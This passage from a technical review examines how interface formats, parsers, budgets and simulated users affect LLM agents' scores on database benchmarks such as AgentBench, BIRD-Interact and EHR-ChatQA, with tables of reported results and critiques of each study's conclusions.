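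The comparison was between general models and models that other teams had trained on recorded runs of AgentBench's environments: AgentLM (the Llama 2 models from *AgentTuning*) and a model from *Agent-FLAN*.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| AgentLM-70B | 42.0% | 2.0% | 13.3% |
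| AgentLM, middle size | 38.0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| *Agent-FLAN* | 28.3% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| AgentLM-7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 27.0% |

AgentLM-70B lost almost its entire score when `Operation` was renamed `Execute`, falling from the best of the four trained models to by far the worst. The general models' scores barely changed, so the renaming didn't make the task harder.

Gu and colleagues conclude that training on recorded runs makes agents much more dependent on the interface. This conclusion is convincing for web shopping, where all three AgentLM models fell from over 50 points to under 5. For the database task, only one of the four models supports it, and the other three did about as well or better with the new names. Gu and colleagues suggest that models have less reason to memorize names when an environment has few actions and plenty of training data, and the database task has only two actions.

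In the paper's example of a failed database run, the agent was asked how many medals the United States had won. It used the new action name but never queried the database. It answered "Total", which is a column header, and then invented further user questions and its own replies. The harness recorded a parsing failure, but counting this run as a format error would miss the bigger problem, because the answer was wrong in any format.

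To measure the preference for familiar names directly, Gu and colleagues let agents use either set of names in the same run. For each task, they divide the number of calls with original names by the number with synonyms, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. They then take the geometric mean over all tasks, where a value of 1 means no preference. An agent that makes three calls with original names and none with synonyms in one task scores (3 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 4. If it makes one call of each kind in a second task, it scores 1 on that task, and its mean over the two is √(4 × 1) = 2.

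In the database task, AgentLM-70B favored the old names with a value of 2.2, and AgentLM-13B had a value of 1.2. The general models favored the new names, with values of 0.4 for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-14B. AgentLM-70B's preference was fairly mild, given how badly it performed without the old names. Its value in the household task was 9.9.

The effect can also change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the same recorded runs. Early on, its database score rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. With more training, the score with the new names recovered and the gap narrowed. A team that tracked only the score with the original names could stop training too early and choose a model that handles the new names poorly.

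Zhang and colleagues' trained models also practiced with the same database tools that the test uses, so their scores of 70% or more could depend partly on those tools. Gu and colleagues studied models that imitate recorded runs, and reinforcement learning may have a different effect. The transfer results are somewhat reassuring because the copies trained on the knowledge graph, the operating system or web shopping had never practiced with `execute_sql`, so their gains can't come from memorizing its name. A test with renamed tools would be an easy way to check whether the additional 16 points from database training depend on the tool names.

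### Where the text rules and the task design live on

DRIFT-BENCH still uses AgentBench's text format. Bao and colleagues add faults to the instructions, such as a missing date or a false assumption. To ask the user about them, the agent must write `Action: Clarify`, then a line naming one of five strategies, then its question. The harness passes the question to a language model that plays the user.

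Bao and colleagues report that faulty instructions reduced performance by about 40% across the models they tested. They also ran the tasks without the third action. A plain question to the user then matches none of the permitted patterns, so it would end the run under AgentBench's original rule. An agent that sensibly asked which date the user meant would fail, just like one that guessed wrong. Some of the drop may therefore come from the format rules, although an agent that can't ask will often fail anyway.

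In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reuse AgentBench's general design to test whether agents learn from experience. Their database environment has 500 MySQL tasks, which cover 22 SQL skills and include changes to tables. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SQL, and the team checked a random 10% of the tasks by hand. As in AgentBench, the harness parses the model's replies and, after a change, compares hashes of the database.

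The agent works through the tasks in a fixed order, and the harness can add the agent's most recent successful runs to the prompt. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Environment | No past runs | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| Knowledge graph | 28% | 35% | 33% | out of memory | out of memory |

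A single example of a successful run more than doubled the database score but added only 3 points on the operating system task and 7 on the knowledge graph task. One example can't teach a model much SQL, but it shows exactly what a valid reply looks like. Many of the failures without examples may therefore have been format errors, as many were in AgentBench's 2023 database task.

The rise from 41% to 73% with four examples is harder to attribute to format. The tasks share SQL skills by design, so the examples, which are recent successes, may contain a query that the model can adapt. Zheng and colleagues' success rates combine the effect of seeing the reply format with the effect of seeing useful SQL. An example that shows the format on an unrelated question, with trivial SQL, would help to separate the two.

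## Experiments that change the format and keep the task

A format rule can lower a score by making the model reason worse or by causing the parser to reject a soundly reasoned reply. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to change the format and keep the questions the same. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used reasoning and classification tasks without databases.

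### The dispute over JSON

Tam and colleagues gave five models the same questions in free text and in structured formats such as JSON. The structured replies had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. Each score is an average over nine wordings of the prompt. The team used a language model to extract the answers from free-text replies, to avoid penalizing odd phrasing. The table shows the scores of four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

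| Model | Free text | JSON | Unparseable JSON replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-3.5 lost 27 points even though almost all its JSON was valid, so the format must have changed the answers themselves. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, but unparseable replies could account for up to 60 of them. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses, which is right for GPT-3.5 but probably wrong for Claude 3 Haiku on this task.

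The order of the fields can also damage reasoning. In one task, the model must join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 wrote the answer before the reasoning in every reply. It scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. Structure can also help. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini's score from 41.6% to 84.9%.

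In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt disputed the findings. Kurt works for .txt, which sells tools for structured output. Kurt mainly objected that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts differed in more than format. One JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON.

Kurt reran the letter puzzle on the same model with better prompts. The model scored 66% with free text, 73% with a prompt asking for JSON, and 77% with the same prompt and enforced JSON. The test has 150 questions, so enforcing JSON added only six correct answers. The enforced format also required exactly four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers in advance. Developers of a database harness can seldom specify the answer that closely.

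Kurt's criticism of the JSON-mode prompt is convincing, and the rerun shows that JSON need not lower scores. But Kurt reran only one small model. The JSON scores in the table come from different prompts, which did describe the fields, so GPT-3.5's lower score with JSON still needs an explanation.

The two sides also disagreed about parsing. Kurt rescored Llama's recorded free-text replies to the letter puzzle. A strict pattern gave 35%, Tam and colleagues' model-based parser gave 57%, and a hand-extended set of patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E". The prompt's worked example had used two names, while the questions used four. After Kurt corrected the example and reran the model, the strict pattern gave 65% and the flexible patterns gave 66%, so the correction had removed nearly all the need for a lenient parser.

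### Reasoning first, formatting second

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten newer models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. They recovered answers from badly formatted replies where they could, so their figures mostly reflect reasoning. On the three reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered the six open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

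Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. Parsing can therefore improve while reasoning gets worse. Letting the model answer freely and then converting the answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened them in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* describes a one-call version, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger word and must follow the format after that.

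Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, by contrast, measured a large loss for the same Haiku model on 100 hard mathematics problems. Fan compared a long JSON template with a prose prompt that asked for the same content:

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Matched prose prompt | JSON |
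|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss came largely from replies cut off by the length limit. Lee and colleagues used simpler templates, which may explain why they saw no loss. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the length limit, so the format itself seems to have interfered with that model's reasoning.

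Forced function calls lowered scores the most. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text and 10% when the interface required a call, because its replies then contained only the call's arguments and no reasoning. When the call was optional, the model made one on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote both reasoning and a call in 70 of its 100 replies, and its score stayed at its free-text level.

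Under AgentBench's text rules, a model should write a thought before every action, which leaves room for reasoning. A function-call harness that forces a call in every round could remove that room. The risk is probably smaller for models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before they reply. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such a scratchpad nearly eliminated the loss on reasoning tasks.

### Constrained decoding for SQL

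Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code and function calls, where a grammar can enforce part of what makes an answer correct. SQL is such a case. Constrained decoding rescales the probabilities of the next tokens (words or parts of words) that the grammar permits:

p′(token) = p(token) / total probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose a model has written `SELECT SUM(` for a hypothetical `parcels` table, and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for `mass`, 0.3 for `weight_g` and 0.1 for `id`. A grammar that contains the table's column names rules out `mass`, which isn't one of them. The probabilities become 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for `weight_g` and 0.25 for `id`. The constraint prevents an SQL error, but it can't ensure that the query includes the condition it needs on `status`.

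*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that restricting output to an SQL grammar improved accuracy for every model tested on Spider's 1,034 development questions. *GRID* (2026) used the same questions with a grammar that also included each database's table and column names. Every query was then valid SQL and used real names, but only 91.3% ran.

Quoting the detected violations back to the model and letting it retry once raised that share to 94.5%. Only 21% of the retries that the system kept turned a wrong result into a right one. About 7% of the questions, roughly 72, triggered a retry, so the retries corrected at most about 15 answers, or 1.5% of the test. As in the InterCode results, more of the SQL ran, but only slightly more of it was correct.

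### Tool calls and text in agent tasks

*Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) describes an SQL agent that builds its queries from a fixed set of typed operations, which the system checks before running them. To separate the effect of the loop from that of the operations, the paper also reports results for raw SQL, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Version | BIRD | EHR-SQL (hospital records) |
|---|---|---|
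| One query, no feedback | 78.5% | 45.9% |
| Loop with raw SQL | 79.1% | 72.2% |

The loop alone added 26 points on the hospital questions but almost nothing on BIRD. According to the paper, structural mistakes such as bad joins are hard to repair in raw SQL because the agent has to rewrite the whole query, and typed operations prevent such mistakes. But the typed version also adds automatic checks, so comparing it with raw SQL doesn't isolate the effect of the action format.

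Putting a query in a function call seems to matter little by itself. *text2ql*, a system that translates questions into database queries, scored 84% to 90% with plain text and 86% to 91% with function calls. Each dataset had 50 questions, so the difference is about one question.

*Live API-Bench* (2025), which turns BIRD's databases into collections of callable functions, shows that a format can improve one part of a task and worsen another, which an average can hide. GPT-4o chose the right functions far more often with native function calls than with calls written as text (an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.20, where 1 is perfect), but it filled in the arguments less accurately (0.42 against 0.71). It completed 3% of the tasks with either format.

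The other comparisons use general tools instead of databases, and their results conflict. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) asked models to write YES or NO next to each tool's name instead of calling tools in JSON. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. The tools took no arguments, so the task was much simpler than writing SQL.

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the test and found a rise from 47.4% with JSON calls to 62.3% with YES/NO lists. Errors fell from 755 to 51. However, two models produced 627 of the 755 errors, and one of them has no built-in support for tool calls. GPT-5 did about equally well with both formats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with JSON, although its data are incomplete.

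The format that worked better for Claude Sonnet 4 depended on the test set-up. In Somma and colleagues' test, it scored 18.8% with native calls and 61.9% with YES/NO lists. In *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, it scored 62.3% with native calls and 35.6% with calls written as text, even with only a small set of tools. *MCPVerse* attributes the drop to a mismatch between its text template and the one used in the model's training. The model often invented the tools' responses instead of waiting for them.

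A small formatting error can also look like a lack of ability. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared JSON calls with calls inside Python scripts for 14 models on 309 tasks. GPT-4o scored 81.9% with JSON calls and 55.0% with scripts, and two other OpenAI models scored 20 and 24 points lower with scripts. All three wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model that didn't make this error, scored 72.2% with JSON calls and 82.8% with scripts.

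### Scoring the same outputs twice

Rescoring stored outputs isolates the effect of the checker, because the model's behavior doesn't change. *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) did this for agents that write Python to analyze tables. Its benchmark, DSEval, labels a result a presentation error if it is nearly right but has the wrong form, such as when the agent prints a table instead of returning it or gives a column the wrong name. The paper reports pass rates with these errors counted as failures and with them ignored. The table shows two of DSEval's four problem sets. Chapyter and CoML are agent programs that can use the same model.

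| Agent and model | Kaggle set, strict | Kaggle set, errors ignored | Exercise set, strict | Exercise set, errors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapyter, GPT-3.5 | 34.1% | 55.3% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CoML, GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| CoML, GPT-4 | 64.9% | 69.7% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| CoML, CodeLlama-34B | 27.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 59.9% |

On the exercises, CoML's lead over Chapyter shrinks from 39 points to 11 when presentation errors don't count. Both ran on GPT-3.5, so most of the gap came from how the agent program got the model to present its results. The lenient rates are somewhat generous, though, because presentation errors also include unsorted tables and outputs that contain the right answer somewhere, and a user might fairly call some of these wrong.

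Strict scoring can also change how models rank. Tam and colleagues scored the same GSM8K replies using either a fixed text pattern or a language model to parse them. Llama 3 8B scored higher than GPT-3.5 with the fixed pattern (46.9% vs. 43.7%), but lower with the language model (55.7% vs. 75.5%).

For current leading models, the choice of parser may matter much less. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) applied a strict and a lenient parser to 3,448 replies from 12 frontier models in a decision task, and both parsers failed on the same 2.2%. But for one specially trained model, the strict parser failed on 13.2% of replies and the lenient one on 0.5%, because the model had learned in training to use a different label with the same meaning.

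Parsing can also fail more often on hard questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed pattern failed to parse 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's replies to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. If database agents behave the same way, the runs that a strict parser ends are harder than average, so fixing the parser would recover fewer successes than the average pass rate suggests.

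*OfficePrism* (2026) scores the database and the written answer separately in office tasks. Across 124 configurations, the median success rate was 82.6% for the database alone and 67.9% when the written answer also had to be right. This difference is an upper limit on the effect of answer format, since some written answers were surely wrong in substance.

### Four versions of one database task

When the harness cuts an interactive run short, rescoring can't show how the run would have finished. In 2023, 53.3% of database runs ended as Invalid Format, and the only way to learn what would have happened is to let such runs continue. AgentBench FC doesn't answer the question either, because it changed more than the interface.

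None of the experiments above compares a strict parser, a lenient parser, a retry and function calls on one database task. A test that did so would keep the model, items, database, temperature, round limit and answer checker the same, and use four versions of the harness:

| Version | What the harness does with a reply it can't use |
|---|---|
| Strict parser | It ends the run as a failure |
| Lenient parser | It accepts a single SQL statement or a clear answer without the required label or fence, and otherwise ends the run |
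| One retry | It repeats the required pattern and asks once more, without using up a round, then ends the run if the second attempt fails |
| Function calls | It ends the run if the reply contains no valid call |

If the model answers the question about parcels sent to Oslo with the right query but omits the `Action` label, either the lenient parser or the retry can keep the run from failing. If it replies only "OK", the lenient parser has nothing to execute, but a reminder may still produce a query. The score difference between the strict and lenient versions therefore measures how often the parser rejected usable work, and the retry shows how often the model could correct itself.

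The three text versions have the same prompt, so they can share each run up to the first malformed reply. The harness would save the conversation and the database at that point, then continue separately under each rule. Runs without a malformed reply would get the same score in all three versions, which removes most of the random variation between them. Sharing runs also means the lenient and retry versions can never score below the strict one.

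Function calls need their own runs because the prompt has to change. The agent should be free to reason before each call, or the test would repeat the problem that Fan found with forced calls. The harness should count invalid calls separately. If function calls score lower than the retry version even though nearly all calls are valid, the parser can't be the reason, so the model must be reasoning worse or writing worse SQL in that format.

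Suppose the four versions score 40%, 52%, 58% and 57% on 300 items. The parser then lowered this model's score by 12 points by rejecting usable replies. The retry added another 6 points, which suggests that some malformed replies contained nothing usable, but that the model could do the task once reminded. Function calls had no clear effect on the quality of the SQL.

That last conclusion would be weak with only 300 items. Suppose the model solves 31 items only with function calls and 34 only in the retry version. Its score with function calls is then 3 items, or 1 point, lower, with a standard error of about √(31 + 34)/300, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +4 points, so function calls could still be lowering the model's score by 5 points. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take several times as many items.

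## BIRD-Interact and EHR-ChatQA: budgets, simulated users and repeated runs

AgentBench and InterCode give the agent a complete question. BIRD-Interact (ICLR 2026) leaves out some of the information, which the agent has to recover from a knowledge base or a simulated user within a budget. GPT-5 completed 17.0% of the tasks when it could choose its own actions, but 8.7% in a fixed conversation.

### Ambiguous requests and a simulated user

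*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes clear questions from LiveSQLBench and makes them ambiguous. The full set has 600 tasks on 22 PostgreSQL databases. In 410 tasks the user wants an analysis, and in the other 190 a change to the database, such as updated rows or a new table.

The tasks contain 3.9 ambiguities on average. Some come from the wording, as when the user asks for "elderly people" and means people over 80. Others concern details of the result, such as the number of decimal places. The team also hid some of the knowledge base's entries, which define the specialist terms for each database, from the agent. In one task, "urgent care" refers to a score called AVS, which depends on two other scores, IF and CPI. The knowledge base defines IF and CPI but not AVS, so the agent has to ask the user about AVS before it can use the other two definitions.

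Each task has an initial question and a follow-up, which the user asks only after the agent has solved the initial one. The follow-up can depend on the earlier work, for example when it is about a table the agent has just created.

A language model plays the user. It has the reference SQL, so it might reveal the solution to an agent that asks for it. To prevent this, the simulator first classifies the agent's question as one about a planned ambiguity, one about something else that the reference SQL can settle, or one it should refuse, and then writes a reply. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, a simulator that used a single prompt mishandled 67.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 4.6% for the two-step version.

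Huo and colleagues also tested seven models on 100 tasks with people playing the user. The models' success rates with people correlated at 0.84 with their success rates under the two-step simulator (using GPT-4o), and at 0.61 with those under the single prompt. Both figures are rough because they come from only seven models. Even with a high correlation, the simulator could be more or less helpful than a real user, because the correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well with both.

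### Two modes and nine actions

The conversation mode (c-Interact) follows a fixed order. The prompt contains the database schema, the meaning of each column and the remaining knowledge base. In each turn, the model either asks one question or writes its final SQL. It must put a question inside one pair of tags and SQL inside a different pair, with a code fence around the SQL. The model may ask one question per planned ambiguity plus three more, which represent the user's patience. If the SQL fails, the model receives feedback and may submit one repaired version. If both versions fail on the user's first request, the run ends without a follow-up.

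In the agentic mode (a-Interact), the model starts with the question alone and chooses among nine actions, each with a price:

| Action | What the agent gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `execute` | The result of its SQL | 1 |
| `get_schema` | The database schema | 1 |
| `get_all_column_meanings` | The meaning of every column | 1 |
| `get_column_meaning` | The meaning of one column | 0.5 |
| `get_all_external_knowledge_names` | A list of the terms in the knowledge base | 0.5 |
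| `get_knowledge_definition` | The definition of one term | 0.5 |
| `get_all_knowledge_definitions` | Every available definition | 1 |
| `ask` | An answer from the simulated user | 2 |
| `submit` | The test result and, after a success, the follow-up | 3 |

Every reply must contain a thought, a target (the user or the database environment) and one action, each in its own tags. The harness reports the remaining budget after each action.

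The total budget for a task is

B = 6 + 2a + 2p

where a is the number of planned ambiguities and p is the user's patience, 3 by default. The prices show how tight this is. The term 2a pays for one question about each ambiguity, and the 6 pays for one submission for each of the task's two questions. Looking up the schema, testing a query or repairing a failed submission has to come out of the patience term.

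A task with four ambiguities, close to the average, has a budget of 6 + 8 + 6 = 20. A careful agent might spend it like this:

| Step | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Get the schema | 1 | 19 |
| Get all column meanings | 1 | 18 |
| List the terms in the knowledge base | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Look up two definitions | 1 | 16.5 |
| Ask the user four questions | 8 | 8.5 |
| Test a query | 1 | 7.5 |
| Submit the first solution | 3 | 4.5 |
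| Test a query for the follow-up | 1 | 3.5 |
| Submit the follow-up solution | 3 | 0.5 |

After a failed submission in this mode, the agent loses 3 units, receives feedback and can continue. But if the first submission in this example had failed, a second would have left only 1.5 units, too few to submit the follow-up. The prompt requires the agent to submit when the budget runs out, so this agent would have had to rely on that forced last attempt.

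With a patience of 0, the budget would be 14, which would let the agent ask its four questions and submit twice but not look at the schema.

### Test cases and rewards

For analysis tasks, the default test removes comments, `DISTINCT` and rounding from the submitted SQL and the reference SQL, then runs both and compares the results. It can ignore row order when the task doesn't require one. A query that returns needless duplicates or too many decimals can therefore pass, which makes this check much more lenient than AgentBench's. An agent can also use 2 units of its budget to ask about decimal places without improving its chances of passing.

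Annotators wrote a separate test for each task that changes the database. One test calls a function the agent was supposed to create and compares the rows it returns with the expected rows.

The tests depend on good reference solutions. The team's expert reviewers accepted the reference SQL for 98.7% of 300 sampled tasks. Jin, Choi and colleagues found an annotation error rate of 52.8% in the original BIRD, which is a separate dataset.

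Each task is worth up to 1 point, and the published reward is the average multiplied by 100:

| Result | Conversation mode | Agentic mode |
|---|---|---|
| First question solved at the first attempt | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First question solved after a repair | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Follow-up solved at the first attempt | 0.3 more | 0.3 more |
| Follow-up solved after a repair | 0.2 more | 0.3 more |

A model that repairs its first solution and then solves the follow-up directly earns 0.8 in the conversation mode and 1.0 in the agentic mode. The agentic mode also allows more attempts. With 20 units, an agent could submit six times and learn each time whether its SQL passed the hidden tests. A real user usually couldn't provide that information, or the score that InterCode's agents see.

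### Results by model and mode

Huo and colleagues ran each model once on the full set. The reward columns give the normalized reward out of 100.

| Model | Conversation: first question | Conversation: both | Conversation: reward | Agentic: first question | Agentic: both | Agentic: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 12.6 | 29.2% | 17.0% | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 18.4 | 27.8% | 12.7% | 23.3 |
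| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.0% | 8.3% | 13.9 | 21.0% | 9.2% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.9 | 20.3% | 10.3% | 17.3 |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20.3 | 19.8% | 8.5% | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.5% | 8.5% | 15.2 | 17.2% | 4.8% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.0% | 10.8% | 17.8 | 13.3% | 4.2% | 10.6 |

The BIRD-INTERACT README, whose latest news item dates from February 2026, has a leaderboard that lists the same seven models with the same rewards. The leaderboard doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

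GPT-5 has the lowest reward in the conversation mode and the highest in the agentic mode. The difference of almost 15 points on first questions is unlikely to be due to chance, because each success rate has a standard error of under 2 points. The modes differ in several ways, including what the prompt contains, how many attempts the model gets and how it must format its replies, so the scores alone don't show what was difficult for GPT-5.

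The single repair in the conversation mode changed the ranking. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on first questions from 15.7% to 22.3%, and GPT-5's from 13.8% to 14.5%. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 would have come fifth instead of third, and GPT-5 would have beaten Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Tasks that change the database were easier than analyses. In the agentic mode, GPT-5 solved 58.4% of the first questions that required a change and 15.6% of those that required an analysis. Huo and colleagues suggest that changes follow standard patterns, while analyses require understanding specialized business rules. The tests may also contribute to the gap, because a handwritten test can check only the effects its author thought of.

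BIRD-Interact also concludes that follow-ups are noticeably harder than first questions, probably because the context is longer. The figures don't support this. Most runs never reach the follow-up. In those that did, the models solved it 46% to 66% of the time in the conversation mode and 28% to 58% in the agentic mode. For every model, this share is higher than its success rate on first questions. The comparison favors follow-ups, since easier tasks are more likely to reach that stage and the planned ambiguities are in the first question, but it gives no sign that follow-ups are the main obstacle.

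### What stops the agents

Models seem to fail mainly because they ask too few questions. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Huo and colleagues traced over 80% of the errors to ambiguities that the model hadn't fully resolved. Agents asked roughly one question per task, although the average task has almost four ambiguities and the prompt includes an instruction in capital letters to ask. The other errors were ordinary SQL mistakes, and the analysis has no category for malformed replies.

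An experiment called memory grafting supports the same conclusion. In the conversation mode, the team gave GPT-5 the clarification dialogues of o3-mini or Qwen3-Coder and had it write only the SQL. Dialogues from either model raised its success rate significantly. GPT-5's own score therefore understated how well it could write SQL when it had the right information. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models asked better questions or just more of them.

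In the agentic mode, models divided their actions differently. Questions and submissions made up 91% of o3-mini's actions and test queries only 4%, while test queries made up 48% of Qwen3-Coder's. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, mixed the two approaches. Across the seven models, success correlated positively with the share of submissions (0.41) and negatively with the share of test queries (−0.52), but with so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

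### Does a larger budget help?

To test the effect of the budget, Huo and colleagues set the user's patience to 0, 3, 5 and 7 on a smaller set of 300 tasks with simpler databases. For an agentic task with four ambiguities, these settings give budgets of 14, 20, 24 and 28. They compared the results with an idealized version of each task, in which the model gets all the missing information at the start and answers in a single turn.

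Performance rose with patience for several models, most clearly for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team says a model satisfies the "interaction test-time scaling law" if, with enough turns, it matches or beats its own score on the idealized task. According to the BIRD-INTERACT (2025) project page, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 does, so the term "law" overstates the finding.

A larger budget therefore helps some models more than others, and these results don't show that it helps all of them. A model that asks only one question when its budget allows several would gain little from more turns.

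An agent's score can change with the patience limit, so two models that tie at a patience of 3 may be far apart at 7. In InterCode, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were almost level when allowed one round and 26 points apart when allowed ten. The default limit also favors agents that use less of the budget, which makes sense if user patience is scarce but can underrate a thorough agent. Huo and colleagues call their agentic setting a stress test and plan to repeat it without a budget. Until then, the published agentic scores measure performance under these particular budget rules.

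### Faults in the evaluation code

On August 22, 2025, the BIRD-INTERACT team fixed a bug in the agentic mode's code that had lowered success rates on follow-up questions. Before testing a follow-up, the harness reruns the agent's solution to the first question to put the database in the right state. That rerun could fail, and correct SQL would then be marked wrong if, for example, it queried a table that the first solution had created. According to the project's README, the bug affected only tasks in which the first solution changed the database.

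The paper appeared in October 2025, so its scores probably come from the corrected code. Agentic follow-up scores from before the fix are too low, so they aren't comparable with later ones.

In November 2025 the team fixed another fault, which had kept the simulated user from parsing some SQL correctly. The README gives no estimate of the effect on scores. It also warns that databases sometimes fail to load and the evaluation runs anyway, so the agent works on empty databases and its score is abnormally low.

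### Solved once in five runs, or in all five

Huo and colleagues ran each model only once because of the cost and because they treated outputs at temperature 0 as deterministic. But a repeatable run doesn't show what the model would do if the user worded an answer differently. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Conversation to Query Execution* with EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark of 366 tasks on two databases of hospital records.

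In EHR-ChatQA, the agent has to clarify a vague question, find out how the database records a drug or a diagnosis, and return an answer, all within 30 actions. In 286 tasks (IncreQA), the user adds conditions step by step. In the other 80 (AdaptQA), the user's next request depends on what the agent finds. For example, a user who learns that no patients are on Lipitor asks about the generic equivalent without naming it. EHR-ChatQA renames all tables and columns because leading models had memorized the original ones.

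The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated user at 1.0, so the user's wording varied from run to run. Lee and colleagues attribute all the variation between runs to the user, although the agent can also search the web, and the results can differ between runs. Another language model checked each conversation, which was rerun if the simulated user had broken its instructions. This keeps most of the simulated user's mistakes from affecting the agent's score.

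With five runs per task, the paper reports four measures:

- SR-5 is the average success rate over the five runs.
- Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one run.
- Pass^5 is the share of tasks solved in all five runs.
- Gap-5 is Pass@5 minus Pass^5.

| Model | IncreQA: average | IncreQA: at least once | IncreQA: all five | AdaptQA: average | AdaptQA: at least once | AdaptQA: all five |
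|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 87.4% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.5% | 68.9% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 41.2% | 1.2% |

o4-mini, the best model on average, solved 53 of the 80 AdaptQA tasks at least once but only 6 every time, a gap of 58.7 points. Its gap on IncreQA was 38.8 points. GPT-4o had a lower average but solved 9 AdaptQA tasks every time, although a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

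One run per task can't reveal this gap, because very different agents can have the same average. The table compares o4-mini's IncreQA results with two hypothetical agents:

| | Average | At least once | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run has an 81.3% chance of success on every task | 81.3% | over 99.9% | 35.5% |
| The agent always solves 81.3% of the tasks and never the others | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
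| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |

A single run would score about 81% in all three cases. A hospital could work around the second agent's failures by learning which questions it can't answer, but the first agent might fail on any question on a given day. The results for o4-mini fall between the two.

The gap also widens with more runs, because succeeding at least once becomes easier and succeeding in all runs becomes harder. A gap over five runs therefore isn't comparable with a gap over three.

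Lee and colleagues examined failed runs of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent failed all five runs of a task, the most common cause (51.9%) was that it missed relevant database entries, such as "Coumadin" for the drug warfarin. When it failed only some of the runs, 75.0% of the errors were in the SQL, typically because the agent forgot an earlier condition. In one example, the user asks about patients with diabetes and then about those over 65. Depending on the wording, the agent either keeps both conditions or counts everyone over 65.

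This kind of failure is hard to notice in use, since the query runs and returns a plausible number.

### DySQL-Bench: repeated runs that change data

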